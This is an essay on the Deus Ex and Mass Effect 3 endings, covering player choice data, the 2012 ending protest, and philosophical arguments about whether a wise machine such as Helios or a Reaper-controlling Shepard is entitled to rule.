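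The geth figures make Destroy's lead more surprising. In the July data, 91% of players either made peace or sided with the geth, so the geth were still alive at the final choice. If the same was true in the November data, at most 9 of Destroy's 45 percentage points would have come from players whose geth were already dead. At least 36 points, or four fifths of Destroy's total, would have come from players who had spared the geth a few hours earlier. This estimate is rough, because the two releases are months apart and may use different units, but it suggests that most players who chose Destroy wiped out the geth by doing so. They may have thought the Reapers too dangerous to leave alive under anyone's control, or they may have wanted Shepard to live.

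### What survives for Deus Ex

Ion Storm does not appear to have published how many players chose each ending in *Deus Ex*. The available evidence is a handful of opinions that people volunteered.

In a feature published before *Human Revolution* came out in 2011, three PC Gamer writers each argued for a different ending to *Deus Ex*, and a fourth voted for a hidden dance party. Tom Francis chose Helios, reasoning that a dictator can fail only through stupidity or evil and that "Helios isn't stupid and I'm not evil". Tony Ellis chose the Illuminati because he wanted human beings, however flawed, to control human destiny. John Walker chose Tong's dark age for the sake of equality. The magazine invited readers to say which ending they had picked but did not count the replies.

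Walker later changed his mind. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?*, he replayed the game fifteen years after first finishing it at 22, and merged with Helios. He now thought that cutting off the world's communications would condemn billions to misery and death. He considered a truly benevolent dictatorship impossible but accepted one in the game "since this is fantasy", so his choice was hardly an endorsement of such a government in real life. He had also misremembered the ending as a sudden choice among three options, and other players who report old choices from memory could make similar mistakes.

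A discussion on the game database MobyGames is the nearest thing to a poll. It began in November 2008, when St. Martyne (2008) asked other users in *Choice* which fate they had chosen for the world. Seven people, including St. Martyne, stated a preference, with five for Tong, two for Helios and none for Everett.

Some of the five had political reasons. St. Martyne thought people must be free to make their own mistakes and that a society run by a perfect machine would stagnate. Another user wrote that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, but also enjoyed the irony of shutting down global communications in a game full of voices in the hero's head. A third hated Tong's idea but sided with him because he seemed nicer than the others. A fourth had played all three endings and found Helios's reasoning surprisingly convincing, but was moved by Tong's parting request that Denton come and find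 him. These reasons vary too much for the five choices to be counted simply as votes against machine rule.

Seven people are also far too few to estimate support for Helios among all players. Even if they had been a random sample, two votes out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71%. They were not a random sample, since they still cared enough about the game to discuss its ending online eight years later.

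A larger poll of volunteers would not solve this. Suppose players were evenly split between Tong and Helios, but Tong's supporters were three times as likely to vote. Tong would then get about three quarters of the votes whether seven or seven thousand people voted. More votes would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for differences between people who vote and people who don't.

Achievement records could avoid the problem of volunteers, since the game logs them automatically. The original *Deus Ex* has no achievements, but *Deus Ex: Revision*, a fan-made overhaul, has 255. One of them, in a list that a user contributed to GameSpot's *Deus Ex Cheats For PC*, goes to players who "became one with everything", which sounds like the Helios ending. The tracking site Exophase follows 4,520 *Revision* players, far more than took part in any forum thread. But people who install a fan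 overhaul of a game from 2000 are unusually devoted to it, and 77 of them have collected every achievement, which requires merging with Helios whether or not they think it's a good idea.

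## Was the protest against Mass Effect 3's ending about machine rule?

Players attacked the ending of *Mass Effect 3* so fiercely in 2012 that BioWare expanded it within four months. Most of what the protesters wrote was not about machine rule, although a machine had offered them the choice of endings and two of the options, Control and Synthesis, left its fleet intact.

### From release to the Extended Cut

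Mass Effect 3 came out on 6 March 2012 and sold nearly a million copies in a day. A campaign called Retake Mass Effect formed before the first weekend, according to *Everything You Need to Know About the Mass Effect 3 Ending Controversy*, which a disappointed fan wrote for The Mary Sue that month. MCV's *Campaign to 'retake' Mass Effect 3 story ending raises over $30,000* reported the organisers' complaint that the game lacked the "wide range of possible outcomes" they had come to expect. To show that they were not simply angry, they collected money for Child's Play, a charity that supplies games to children's hospitals. Reilly (2012) reported in *Mass Effect 3 Ending Petition Raises $80K* that the drive had raised $80,000 in less than two weeks when it ended. The Escapist's *Child's Play Halts Retake Mass Effect Donation Drive* explains that the charity had asked them to stop because people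 wrongly assumed it was connected with the petition.

On 17 March, Hilliard (2012), in *Mass Effect 3 Ending Fighter Goes To The FTC*, reported that a player had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The player, who posted as El_Spiko, had read a list of promises from advertisements and interviews and thought the game kept none of them. El_Spiko was complaining about a product, and could have made the same complaint about an ending that had nothing to do with machine rule.

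Three people in Britain made a similar complaint about the publisher, Electronic Arts, which had advertised "radically different ending scenarios". The advertising regulator, the ASA, rejected the complaint. It found the three options "thematically quite different" and thought most consumers would realise that a game can have only so many outcomes.

BioWare first defended the ending. Casey Hudson, the executive producer, said "I didn't want the game to be forgettable", quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect 3 ending still open, BioWare "has ruled nothing out"*. In mid-March he wrote that the team had always intended a bittersweet ending, but he accepted that some players needed "more closure, more answers", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Mass Effect 3 publisher struck by FTC complaints over game ending*. Ray Muzyka then promised new content in a public letter, *To Mass Effect 3 players,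 from Dr. Ray Muzyka, co-founder of BioWare*. He cited the wish for clarity and closure as an example of criticism based on valid principles.

BioWare announced the Extended Cut on 5 April. In a forum poll posted that day, 84% of 2,982 voters said it would not be enough, according to International Business Times' *'Mass Effect 3' Ending*. When the Extended Cut came out on 26 June, players could still choose Control or Synthesis.

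### Good reviews and angry players

Muzyka pointed out that more than 75 critics had given the game a perfect score. But users of the review site Metacritic were giving it an average of 3.7 out of 10. The two groups probably disagreed less than these scores suggest, because critics were rating the whole game and many players were using their scores to protest about its last few minutes. According to The Mary Sue, many of the hostile reviewers said they had loved everything before the ending.

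Psychology of Games offers another explanation for why those minutes mattered. In the 1990s, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked colonoscopy patients to rate their pain every minute and then rate the procedure as a whole. The overall ratings depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. A bad ending could likewise spoil the memory of a hundred good hours, whatever it was about. But critics saw the same ending, so this can't be the only reason players were angrier than critics.

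Polls show how angry players were. RPGWatch reported one on BioWare's forum in which 36,601 people voted that the endings "suck" and 881 that they were fine. Destructoid's *Mass Effect 3 fans petition BioWare to change the ending* reported another in which 97% of 11,430 voters wanted a more positive ending. International Business Times UK's *'Mass Effect 3' Ending Controversy* cited a Reddit survey in which 58.8% of respondents hated the ending and 1.3% loved it.

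These were polls of volunteers, but even a perfectly representative sample would not have shown whether players objected to machine rule. Someone who thought Control was the best way to run the galaxy could have voted for a brighter ending because they wanted to see Control working.

### What players complained about

The Mary Sue's writer read many forum posts and found that the main grievances were lack of choice, lack of closure and plot holes. Just before the Extended Cut came out, Kotaku's *What Are You Hoping to Get Out of Mass Effect* gave a similar list. Neither piece mentions who would hold power after the ending.

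Part of the complaint about choice was that the closing scenes were nearly identical, with the same explosions in red, blue or green. A fan sent BioWare 400 cupcakes iced in the three colours, all vanilla underneath, according to Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited*.

The complaint that the endings were the same is strong evidence against a political reading of the protest. Destroy leaves the existing governments in place, while Control puts an AI with an unbeatable fleet above them. Anyone concerned mainly with who would govern would hardly have called these the same. Players were complaining mostly about what they saw on screen, and the original game showed them almost nothing of the new order. Even so, if the prospect of an AI ruler had alarmed them, they would more likely have complained that one ending was far worse than another.

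Players also complained that their earlier decisions seemed not to count. In the last mission of *Mass Effect 2*, any member of Shepard's squad could die, depending on how the player had prepared and whom they chose for each task. Players expected the end of the trilogy to reflect their choices at least as much, and Hudson had promised a "very definitive ending" to anyone who rallied the whole galaxy. Even small details failed to match what players had done. The essayist Sparky Clarkson complained in Kotaku Australia that his dying Shepard remembered Liara, an old fling, and not Garrus, her current lover.

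The Mary Sue illustrated the lack of closure by comparing the ending to a version of *The Lord of the Rings* that stops with Frodo and Sam lying on the side of Mount Doom. Plot holes made this worse. According to the game's own encyclopedia, a ruptured relay can ruin any Earth-like planet in its system, so the original ending seemed to kill the peoples Shepard had saved, whichever option the player chose. Clarkson also noticed that crew members who had just been fighting on Earth escaped, without explanation, on Shepard's ship and crashed on a planet where two of them could not digest the food.

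Some players did object on moral grounds. In Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, the critic Katherine Cross quotes her partner's description of the ending as "choose-your-colour genocide". She objects to the death of the geth and the lack of consent to Synthesis, and argues that Control effectively enslaves the Reapers. This last objection is serious if Reapers are conscious, but it concerns their treatment rather than the freedom of the people living under them.

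### What researchers found

Academic studies mostly explain the protest as a struggle over who controlled the story. Their methods are better suited to that question than to counting how many people made each complaint.

*An End, Once and for All* (Pagel, 2023), a Georgia State University dissertation, combines a history of the controversy with an analysis of the game and a study of how players and developers negotiated online. Pagel argues that players feel they partly own a game because they help produce it by playing, and that they protest to regain control of the story when they think they have lost it. On this account, dislike of a single plot point, such as Control or Synthesis, could not explain the protest.

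UT Austin's *Assuming Direct Control* (2012) reaches a similar view from much thinner evidence. In this blog post, a sociologist who had just finished the game uses her own disappointment to illustrate the sociological distinction between agency (the ability to make one's own choices) and structure (the rules and circumstances that limit them). She had accepted the limits BioWare set throughout the series but felt that the ending suddenly made them too narrow. The post explains her reaction well, but one player's experience is not enough to generalise from.

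Burgess and Jones (2017), in *Is It Too Much to Ask That We're Allowed to Win*, sorted players' posts from a BioWare forum by recurring themes. The players were attached to the characters, expected to see the consequences of their choices, and did not feel they had won unless the story ended well for its world and its people. Some thought Shepard was acting out of character. However, Burgess and Jones chose posts about how the ending depicted the players' own characters, so attachment to those characters was likely to feature heavily, and posts about whether the Catalyst had any right to rule might have been left out.

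The protesters did sometimes sound political. Clarkson wrote that the ending had turned a creative partnership into "adversarial dictation", but he meant dictation by BioWare. The studio had also encouraged players to expect a say. In *BioWare Writer Reflects On Mass Effect And Dragon Age's Series-Spanning Choices*, series writer Trick Weekes told Kenneth Shepard (2026) that branching stories appeal to people by making them feel responsible for what happens, and that this "sets a really high bar". A player could feel cheated of that responsibility without having a view on how a galaxy should be governed.

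### The indoctrination theory

One group of fans did treat the Catalyst's offer as a trap. According to the indoctrination theory, the Reaper Harbinger is taking over Shepard's mind, and everything after its beam strikes Shepard in London is a hallucination. On this reading, Control and Synthesis are tricks to make the player surrender, and Shepard resists by choosing Destroy.

Windows Central describes much of the evidence. Anderson claims to have followed Shepard into the beam that leads to the Citadel, yet he is ahead. An admiral radios Shepard, although he has no reason to think Shepard is alive. The Catalyst looks like the boy from Shepard's nightmares. The Reapers have already corrupted the Illusive Man and Saren, the villain of the first game, with temptations much like Control and Synthesis. Destroy is the only ending that Shepard may survive, and believers interpret that survival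 as waking up.

Careless or hurried writing would explain most of this equally well, and some features of the game count against the theory. Some badly prepared players are offered only Destroy, the choice that frees Shepard according to the theory, and Reapers trying to trick Shepard would surely not leave that as the only option. Shepard's survival also depends on military strength, and it is hard to see why a larger fleet would help someone wake from a hallucination.

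BioWare was friendly about the indoctrination theory but never adopted it. *BioWare Brushes Off Mass Effect 3 "Indoctrination" Ending Theory* (Taylor, 2012) reports that when asked about it at a fan convention in April 2012, Michael Gamble of BioWare replied only that "it illustrates how committed the fanbase is". Chris Hepler denied the theory in 2021, explaining that the writers never held the meetings they would have needed to plant clues, according to Gamepressure's *Bioware Impressed by Indoctrination Theory From Mass Effect 3*. The writers made the scene a little strange because Shepard is close to death.

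The theory still contains a sensible political idea, that advice deserves caution when the adviser benefits if you take it. If a bank on trial for fraud proposed its own punishment, a judge would want to hear from somebody else, even if everything the bank said was true. The same caution applies to the Catalyst, whose preferred option spares its fleet.

But this is distrust of a particular adviser. If the Catalyst could prove that Control would work exactly as it says, someone who had rejected the offer only because it might be a trick would have no reason to refuse, but someone who thinks that no machine is entitled to rule would still refuse. Believers in the theory may not have been distrustful at all, since it also let them treat the mistakes in a story they loved as deliberate clues. The Mary Sue found that most fans on both sides of the debate wanted a new ending, believers because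 they thought BioWare owed them the real one and the others because they wanted the plot holes fixed.

The theory is another reason to be careful with the later figures that put Destroy first. A player who believed the theory could choose Destroy to wake Shepard up, thinking no geth would really die.

### Defences and second thoughts

The best defence of the ending is that people facing a vastly superior enemy should not expect good options. John Perich makes this case in Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices* (2013). He concludes that Shepard has to destroy the whole system because the relays are part of the Reapers' trap. He compares this with Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion*, in which a leader destroys her civilisation's teleportation network to save humanity from AIs. Perich could hardly think of a happier ending that would still be believable.

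This justifies the loss of the relays, which BioWare undid in the Extended Cut, but it does not explain why the enemy's commander sets the options. Perich also shows how little the debate was about government. He writes that Shepard can choose only the "tone" of the new galaxy, with docile Reapers or without them. For anyone worried about machine rule, whether the Reapers remain would be the most important difference between the endings.

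His readers mostly replied that he was defending the ending against a complaint they weren't making. They had expected a sad conclusion, and several didn't object to losing the relays, but they thought BioWare had told it badly, and one called it a *2001: A Space Odyssey* solution to a *Lord of the Rings* problem.

Later opinions were mixed. Some Windows Central staff, asked in 2021, thought the outrage had been overblown. PC Gamer still found the ending disappointing but had become more comfortable with the risks BioWare took. Dorian Kieken, a development director on the game, told TheGamer that the whole of *Mass Effect 3* was the trilogy's ending, and that players had not appreciated how many stories it concluded before the final choice.

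Cross changed her mind in the other direction. In 2012 she thought the ending was flawed but misunderstood, and would have agreed with the critic Kenneth Shepard that a series about living with consequences should have no perfect outcome. After replaying the trilogy in 2020, she decided that *Mass Effect* had always been about achieving ideal outcomes. She now calls the ending a toxic power fantasy, because it lets one hero exterminate peoples or ways of life and never challenges the decision. She objects to Commander Shepard's unchecked power rather than to a machine's.

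### How much of the protest was about who should rule?

Only a small part of the protest can be read as being about machine rule, and that part was mostly about how Shepard makes the decision. One of Perich's readers objected that Shepard could not even pretend to defy the AI's options. Rachel Kaser of Windows Central pointed out that other characters argue for and against every other big decision in the series but are silent about this one. Both complaints fit the view that a decision needs a proper procedure to be legitimate, but they would apply equally if the Catalyst were a human general.

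If players had objected mainly to Control and Synthesis, BioWare's Extended Cut expansion should have satisfied almost nobody, because it kept both. Reactions were mixed, but El_Spiko, who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, was pleased with it. When BioWare later tried to reconcile the endings for its cancelled sequel, the writer Catherynne Valente wanted to avoid making players "feel like nothing mattered", according to GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings*.

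The petitions come closest to stating what the protesters wanted instead. One petitioner, quoted by PC Gamer, wanted Shepard to live and a way to kill the Reapers without also killing the geth. Another petition, with 13,000 signatures, called for choices to affect the ending, so that someone who played perfectly might see Shepard and Liara grow old together with their children. In the first petitioner's ending, the old governments would survive and nobody would have to decide whether a machine should replace them. That petitioner may have preferred those governments to an AI, or may just have wanted to win without losing anyone.

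## Is a wise and well-meaning machine entitled to rule?

The protest against *Mass Effect 3* was mostly about storytelling, but the three PC Gamer writers who each defended a different ending of *Deus Ex* were arguing about who should govern. Their brief, partly joking arguments raise questions about rule by the wise that philosophers have asked since Plato.

### What the three writers argued

Tom Francis, who merged with Helios in Deus Ex, worried only that the resulting ruler might be stupid or evil. He expected the AI's knowledge and computing power to survive the merger, so it wouldn't be stupid. He decided that Helios could want things but didn't know what to want, so it needed a human to tell it good from bad, and he concluded, "Better me than Everett or Page."

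Tony Ellis sided with the Illuminati because they were human, without claiming that they would govern well. He thought that culture would not flourish in a perfect world run by a machine, and he quoted Orson Welles's remark that Italy under the murderous Borgias produced Michelangelo and Leonardo, while five centuries of Swiss peace produced the cuckoo clock. Welles says this in *The Third Man* as a racketeer who sells diluted penicillin, which makes it an odd argument for rule by a secret group. Ellis's wish to keep humans in control is more serious, but Everett's plan gives that control to a small committee, and ordinary people would have no more of it than under Helios.

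John Walker first chose Tracer Tong's dark age in Deus Ex. He saw the game as an attack on capitalism and the gap between rich and poor, and thought that only wiping out communications technology could destroy the conspiracy behind that gap. When he replayed the game for Rock Paper Shotgun, he chose Helios instead. The human suffering Tong's plan would cause had put him off it, and he was no longer sure why he had picked it. He also refused to give Everett any power, because Everett had lied to an old man and tormented him with false promises.

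### Could the merged ruler go wrong?

Francis's argument, with its missing step filled in, goes like this:

1. A dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil.
2. Helios is not stupid, and the merged ruler will keep its intelligence.
3. The human who merges with it is not evil, and the merged ruler will keep that person's values.
4. The merged ruler will therefore govern well.
5. Anyone who will govern well is entitled to rule.

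Francis never states the last step. Without it, he has shown at most that the merged ruler would be good at the job.

Walker's change of mind is a good counterexample to the claim that only stupidity or evil can ruin a dictator. At 22 he was presumably neither stupid nor evil, yet he chose a plan that he later thought would be a catastrophe. A ruler can also fail because it lacks information or breaks down. St. Martyne, who started the forum discussion about the endings, worried that a bug might drive the new being mad. Intelligent and decent people also disagree on many questions, such as how much freedom to give up during a plague, so some of them will think Helios has gone wrong whatever it decides.

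It is also unclear whether the human's values would survive. In dialogue that nulltheorem quotes, Denton asks what will happen to him, and part of Helios's answer is "We are our choices." The essay takes this to mean that Denton's self will become the moral framework of something larger. That is hopeful, because Helios doesn't say which choices the new being will make. Nobody outside could check afterwards, since the merged ruler might sincerely claim to be Denton even if it had changed a great deal. PC Gamer's list of drawbacks includes the question of how much control the AI would give its human partner.

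Even if the values do survive, "not evil" is a low standard for someone who is about to settle every dispute on Earth. In the eighteenth century, many people who were kind to their families and honest in business saw nothing wrong with slavery. If one of them had merged with Helios, the merged ruler might have kept slavery and run it very efficiently.

Good values might also change under unlimited power. Plato makes this point in a myth in *Laws*. The god Cronos knew that no human could have unchecked control of human affairs without "becoming filled with pride and injustice" (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), so he put daemons, beings nobler than humans, in charge of cities, just as people, not oxen, look after oxen.

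This is close to Helios's own argument that ambition makes human beings unfit to govern, but it counts against the merger, because Cronos kept humans out of office and Francis wants to put himself in office. Plato's speaker also wants officials to be servants of the law, and doesn't suggest waiting for the daemons to return. He foresees ruin for any state where the law is weaker than its officials. Denton and Helios would make the law themselves, so it could not restrain them.

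### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

Even if the merged ruler avoided all these dangers, Francis would still need to show that a good ruler is entitled to rule. The classic argument for this is in Plato's *The Republic*, where Socrates says that the philosophers who know what is truly good should guard the city, since nobody would want a blind guard. He also says they can be trusted because a mind absorbed in learning has weaker desires for money and pleasure, like a stream diverted into another channel. Francis relies on a machine for intelligence and a man for goodness, but Plato expects the love of knowledge to produce both.

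Socrates compares the city to a ship. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one true pilot as a stargazer. The comparison is convincing about skill, but a pilot's skill does not determine where the ship should go. Passengers who paid to reach Sicily can complain if the pilot takes them expertly to Egypt. Plato would answer that his philosophers also know the right destination, but people who disagree about how to live are unlikely to accept that.

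Aristotle raised a different problem, which the political philosopher David Estlund discusses in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). Even the wisest person in a city will usually decide better with the help of others, so superior wisdom is not a reason to rule alone. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser that consulting others would gain nothing. He thought that person ought to rule and that it would be ridiculous for anyone else to claim authority. Helios does not seem to qualify, because it says that it needs human understanding and so still has something to learn from people. It also proposes to learn this from only one person.

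Estlund is willing to assume that some people know best what should be done and would do it, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he argues, whether Catholics were entitled to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true.

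Estlund thinks that a claim to authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many that are mistaken. A man who objects because the arrangement does not make him king can be ignored, but someone with a decent reason to doubt the supposed expert cannot. He tests this idea on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education may well make people wiser, but the educated may also be richer than average or more often white, with prejudices that cancel out the benefit. Even if a government chose a group of educated voters that matched the population in race, class and gender, he says, people could reasonably suspect some other bias that nobody had thought to measure.

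The same doubt applies to Helios. It has no race or class, but it came from surveillance systems that Everett and Page built. On Estlund's view, a citizen's reasonable suspicion that this left Helios biased is enough to defeat its claim to authority, even without proof.

Caplan answers in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do so without knowing better. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan goes further and argues that Estlund's objections would defeat the case for democracy too. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority is a boss, but says that some bosses are legitimate. In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he defends democracy by arguing that people who think together can do better than chance, and that democracy doesn't require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser than they are.

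That explains why democracy is easier to accept than rule by experts, but a reasonable person might still want a government that does much better than chance. Mulligan may therefore be right that Estlund's test is too strict. Even so, rejecting that test for authority would not show that Helios passes another.

### A defence of rule by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects the idea that people have a basic right to vote. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he argues that a government is a tool, and that the right one is whichever feasible government would have the best consequences, impartially assessed.

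Arneson imagines five strangers in danger on a steep mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers who have led others to safety, and two are complete novices. The novices want an equal vote on the route, but the climbers are stronger and force them to follow. Arneson sides with the climbers because a bad decision would endanger everyone on the rope, so they are not simply forcing the novices to be safe for their own good. He then makes the mountain so tall that the descent takes the rest of their lives, to show that his answer does not depend on the emergency being short.

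The argument for putting the climbers in charge relies on conditions that Helios does not meet. The climbers have a record of success that the novices can learn about, whereas Helios has so far only given a few orders to the police in Hong Kong. All five people want to get off the mountain, but the people of a planet want many different things. Arneson also suggests that the climbers would let the novices go their own way if this did not make the others worse off, but people under a world government have nowhere else to go.

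Arneson does not think experts have a right to rule either. They might make better laws and still produce a worse society, since voting may make people more public-spirited and cooperative. He supports democracy in today's conditions because he expects it to work better than the alternatives. So even a leading defender of justification by results would reject Francis's unstated last step. For Arneson, competence matters only if giving power to the competent would make things go better than any other feasible arrangement.

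### Decisions that people cannot follow

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, extends Estlund's worry to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that legitimate decision-making has to let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. His argument applies at least as well to Helios, though he is not writing about an AI that seizes power.

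He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. Software puts each item on whichever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. This saves space and time, but workers cannot find anything until the software plans a route for them. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works.

Danaher thinks this level of understanding is not enough when a government uses force. If an algorithm picks out a shopkeeper for a tax investigation, he needs more than an assurance that it usually catches tax evaders. He needs to be able to examine and challenge the factors it used, though he does not have to understand every line of code. Under Helios, he might have no way to challenge the decision, and the explanation might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

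Such systems have real benefits, and Danaher does not want to dismantle them all. Algorithms already predict some things better than human experts, and careful designers might make them less prejudiced than the officials they replace. He considers several ways to keep people involved, including human review and partnerships between people and their own algorithms, but doubts that any would be enough alone.

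His example of a partnership suggests a problem for the merger. Teams of one human and one computer played better chess than either did alone, but top players could weaken a team by overruling the computer too readily. Denton's values may have little effect if he defers to Helios, but if he often overrules it, he may spoil the competence that made the merger attractive.

Francis could reply that he would choose the aims and leave the methods to Helios. That works in chess, where the aim is always to win, but aims and methods are harder to separate in government. Closing a rural hospital to pay for two city clinics is a decision about method that also settles whose lives matter most. Even a perfect merger would bring only one person inside the ruler's mind, and everyone else would understand its decisions no better than before.

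### Who could correct a mistake?

Voters do not understand most of what an elected government does either. According to Cato Unbound's summary, the political philosopher Loren Lomasky thinks it is enough that they can "throw the rascals out". People can notice that the price of bread has doubled without knowing any economics, and elections let them act on that knowledge. The subjects of Helios could not vote it out and would have to rely on it to notice the problem itself.

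A reliable ruler that nobody can remove could produce more years of bad government than less reliable rulers whom voters can replace. Suppose one elected government in four turns out badly, and voters replace it at the next election. Over a century, people would have about 25 years of bad government. Now suppose Helios has only a 1% chance each year of going wrong, but nobody can remove or repair it once it does. It would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of going wrong within a century. On average, its subjects would have about 37 bad years out of 100, and if it had gone wrong, the bad government would continue into the next century.

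These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the average would fall to about five bad years in the first century. But someone who cares only about results still has a strong reason to want a way to remove the ruler, because a permanent ruler has to be extremely reliable to do better than a mediocre one that people can replace.

Denton could perhaps give a human council the power to switch Helios off. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this might not be enough, because the council would have to be able to use that power with only the abilities it has. In existing institutions, such as central banks, one safeguard can work when another fails. Rost argues that under a superintelligent ruler, safeguards begin to fail together because they all depend on people's ability to tell what the ruler is doing.

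*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly warns that people would come to obey such a ruler blindly, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. That is too sweeping, since people can recognise hunger or mass arrests however intelligent their ruler is. Slower harms are harder to detect, though, and Helios would control the communications hub, so the public would have to judge its performance from news it could edit.

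This also weakens Joseph Raz's argument that people should obey an authority if doing so helps them act on reasons they already have. In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff discusses the objection that an expert's orders lose their value if people can't reliably tell who the expert is. A wise Helios and a merely persuasive one might look the same to the people deciding whether to obey.

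### Shepard under the same tests

Control in *Mass Effect 3* does worse on most of these tests. The Catalyst warns that Shepard will lose the connection to humanity, which is a reason to doubt that Shepard's values would survive intact. Those values may not have been good enough to begin with, since the ending is also open to a Shepard who has been ruthless for three games. The new ruler might reign for millions of years, far longer than anyone's character has ever had to last. Nobody could correct a mistake by force, because Shepard would command the Reapers, which were already defeating the galaxy's combined fleets.

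Even if a merciful Shepard never misused this power, people would not be free by the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and people are dominated if somebody could interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. Rost applies this standard to a perfectly benevolent AI and concludes that its subjects would lack freedom unless they could effectively challenge its decisions.

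Arneson tests Pettit's view with a troll who lives under a bridge. The troll could stop anyone from crossing, but everybody knows it is firmly committed to leaving people alone. On Pettit's definition the troll dominates them, yet they can look it in the eye without fear. Arneson argues that such harmless domination may be worth accepting if it prevents people from bullying one another. The same argument could apply to a guardian that used the Reapers to stop wars.

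The example works because everybody knows what the troll is like. Players learn Shepard's intentions from the closing speech, but the people of the galaxy see the machines that were killing them a day earlier. Some of them would have good reason to be afraid even if Shepard were trustworthy.

### The best reply for Helios

Denton cannot choose an elected government. Everett offers him a secret elite, Tong offers a collapse, and if he does nothing, Page will become a tyrant. Helios's defenders can therefore say it's unfair to reject Helios for being unelected, because none of its rivals would face an election either. Arneson argues more generally that an undemocratic government could be the right choice even if its results would be miserable, as long as every other feasible system would do worse. Walker's second choice makes sense by this argument, since he only had to think Helios was better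 than Everett's lies and Tong's mass deaths.

Tong's supporters could object that the options are not equally undemocratic. Some of the small surviving communities might elect their leaders, and their citizens could probably follow what the government was doing, as Danaher wants. But Tong would cut off the world's communications without asking anyone, and many of those communities might never hold an election.

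If the comparison does favour Helios, Denton may be justified in choosing it, but it doesn't follow that Helios has a right to rule or that people have a duty to obey it. When a bus driver collapses, a passenger who grabs the wheel and steers to safety has done the right thing, but has no claim to drive the bus the next day or to choose its route.

The reply also weakens as soon as the emergency ends. Denton has no democratic option because he is in an underground base with Page a few hours from success. Once Helios controls the network, it could organise a worldwide vote. An elected government would then be a feasible alternative, and Arneson's standard would require Helios to show that it still did better. Arneson adds that a state should give way if it can survive only by unjustly restricting people's liberty. Helios presents itself as a permanent improvement on democracy and never offers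 to hold that vote.

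## May one person decide for everyone without asking?

During an epidemic, an engineer at a waterworks secretly adds a safe medicine to a town's water, and the epidemic ends. The townspeople might keep the medicine in their water and still dismiss the engineer, because whether the new arrangement is good is a separate question from whether the engineer had any right to impose it.

Both questions apply to every ending of *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3*, including those with no machine ruler. Tracer Tong's plan leaves nobody in charge of the world, but JC Denton would still cut off everyone's communications on his own authority. In an anniversary article for Kotaku, the critic Kenneth Shepard describes the three original choices in *Mass Effect 3* as "genocide, dictatorship, or forced evolution", and suggests that perhaps no one person should have so much power.

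### What authority does Commander Shepard have?

Two readers argued about Commander Shepard's authority in the comments on John Perich's essay on Overthinking It. One made fun of a series in which national leaders defer to "a midranked naval officer from a foreign military". The other replied that Shepard is a Spectre, an agent who enforces the will of the galaxy's ruling Council and can go outside the law to keep the galaxy safe. That gives Shepard some authority to fight the Reapers, but it is hard to see how it could cover rebuilding the body of every citizen the Council represents, let alone the bodies of people it does not represent.

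The Crucible project is the nearest thing to public permission. Many species helped build the Crucible to stop the Reapers, so they presumably wanted Shepard to fire it. This counts in favour of Destroy, because the builders thought they were making a weapon. But they did not know what it would do, and none of them agreed to Synthesis or to a new commander for the Reapers.

By this point, players have also had a lot of practice deciding for others. Youngblood, in *When (and What) Queerness Counts*, argues that the game teaches them to treat whole peoples as numbers, because each ally adds points to the war effort. Faking the cure for the krogan's disease earns the most points, because the krogan then send soldiers and the salarians, who designed the disease, send ships. Shepard can tell the Catalyst that organic beings "think for ourselves, make our own choices", but Youngblood argues that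 the player has had to think like a machine for the whole game. Past manipulation may explain why some players never noticed that nobody had asked the rest of the galaxy, though it doesn't excuse the final choice.

### The objection to Synthesis

Synthesis reaches more people than any other ending. In *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst says that it will "alter the matrix of all organic life in the galaxy". That includes newborn babies, people in comas, species that have never heard of the war, and the younger civilisations that even the Reapers leave alone.

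Synthesis may change minds as well as bodies. The Catalyst promises that synthetics will understand organics, which would alter how synthetics think. It also says that the civilisations stored in the Reapers "will be connected to all of us". This could mean access to a shared library or a link between minds like the one Denton proposes in *Invisible War*. Someone might accept the library but refuse the link, and Shepard cannot ask the Catalyst which one it means.

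Mass Effect 3 shows no way to reverse Synthesis. Voters can repeal a tax that a government imposed without asking, and the treasury can return the money, but a person who hates the result of Synthesis can't go back to their old body or move somewhere the change has not reached. Their children will presumably inherit it too.

Some critics have therefore called Synthesis forced assimilation. Input's *'Mass Effect 3' works better as propaganda than an RPG* describes it as "eugenic assimilation" and as morally identical to the harvest, because both turn many peoples into one. One of Perich's readers compared Synthesis to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet. The reader could not see why being cyborgs would make everyone get along, unless some program in their heads forced them to.

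Input goes too far in calling the two identical. The Reapers end people's lives as individuals, whereas people go home to their families after Synthesis, and the epilogue still shows krogan and quarians as separate peoples. But in both cases someone else decides what is good for people, and their refusal makes no difference.

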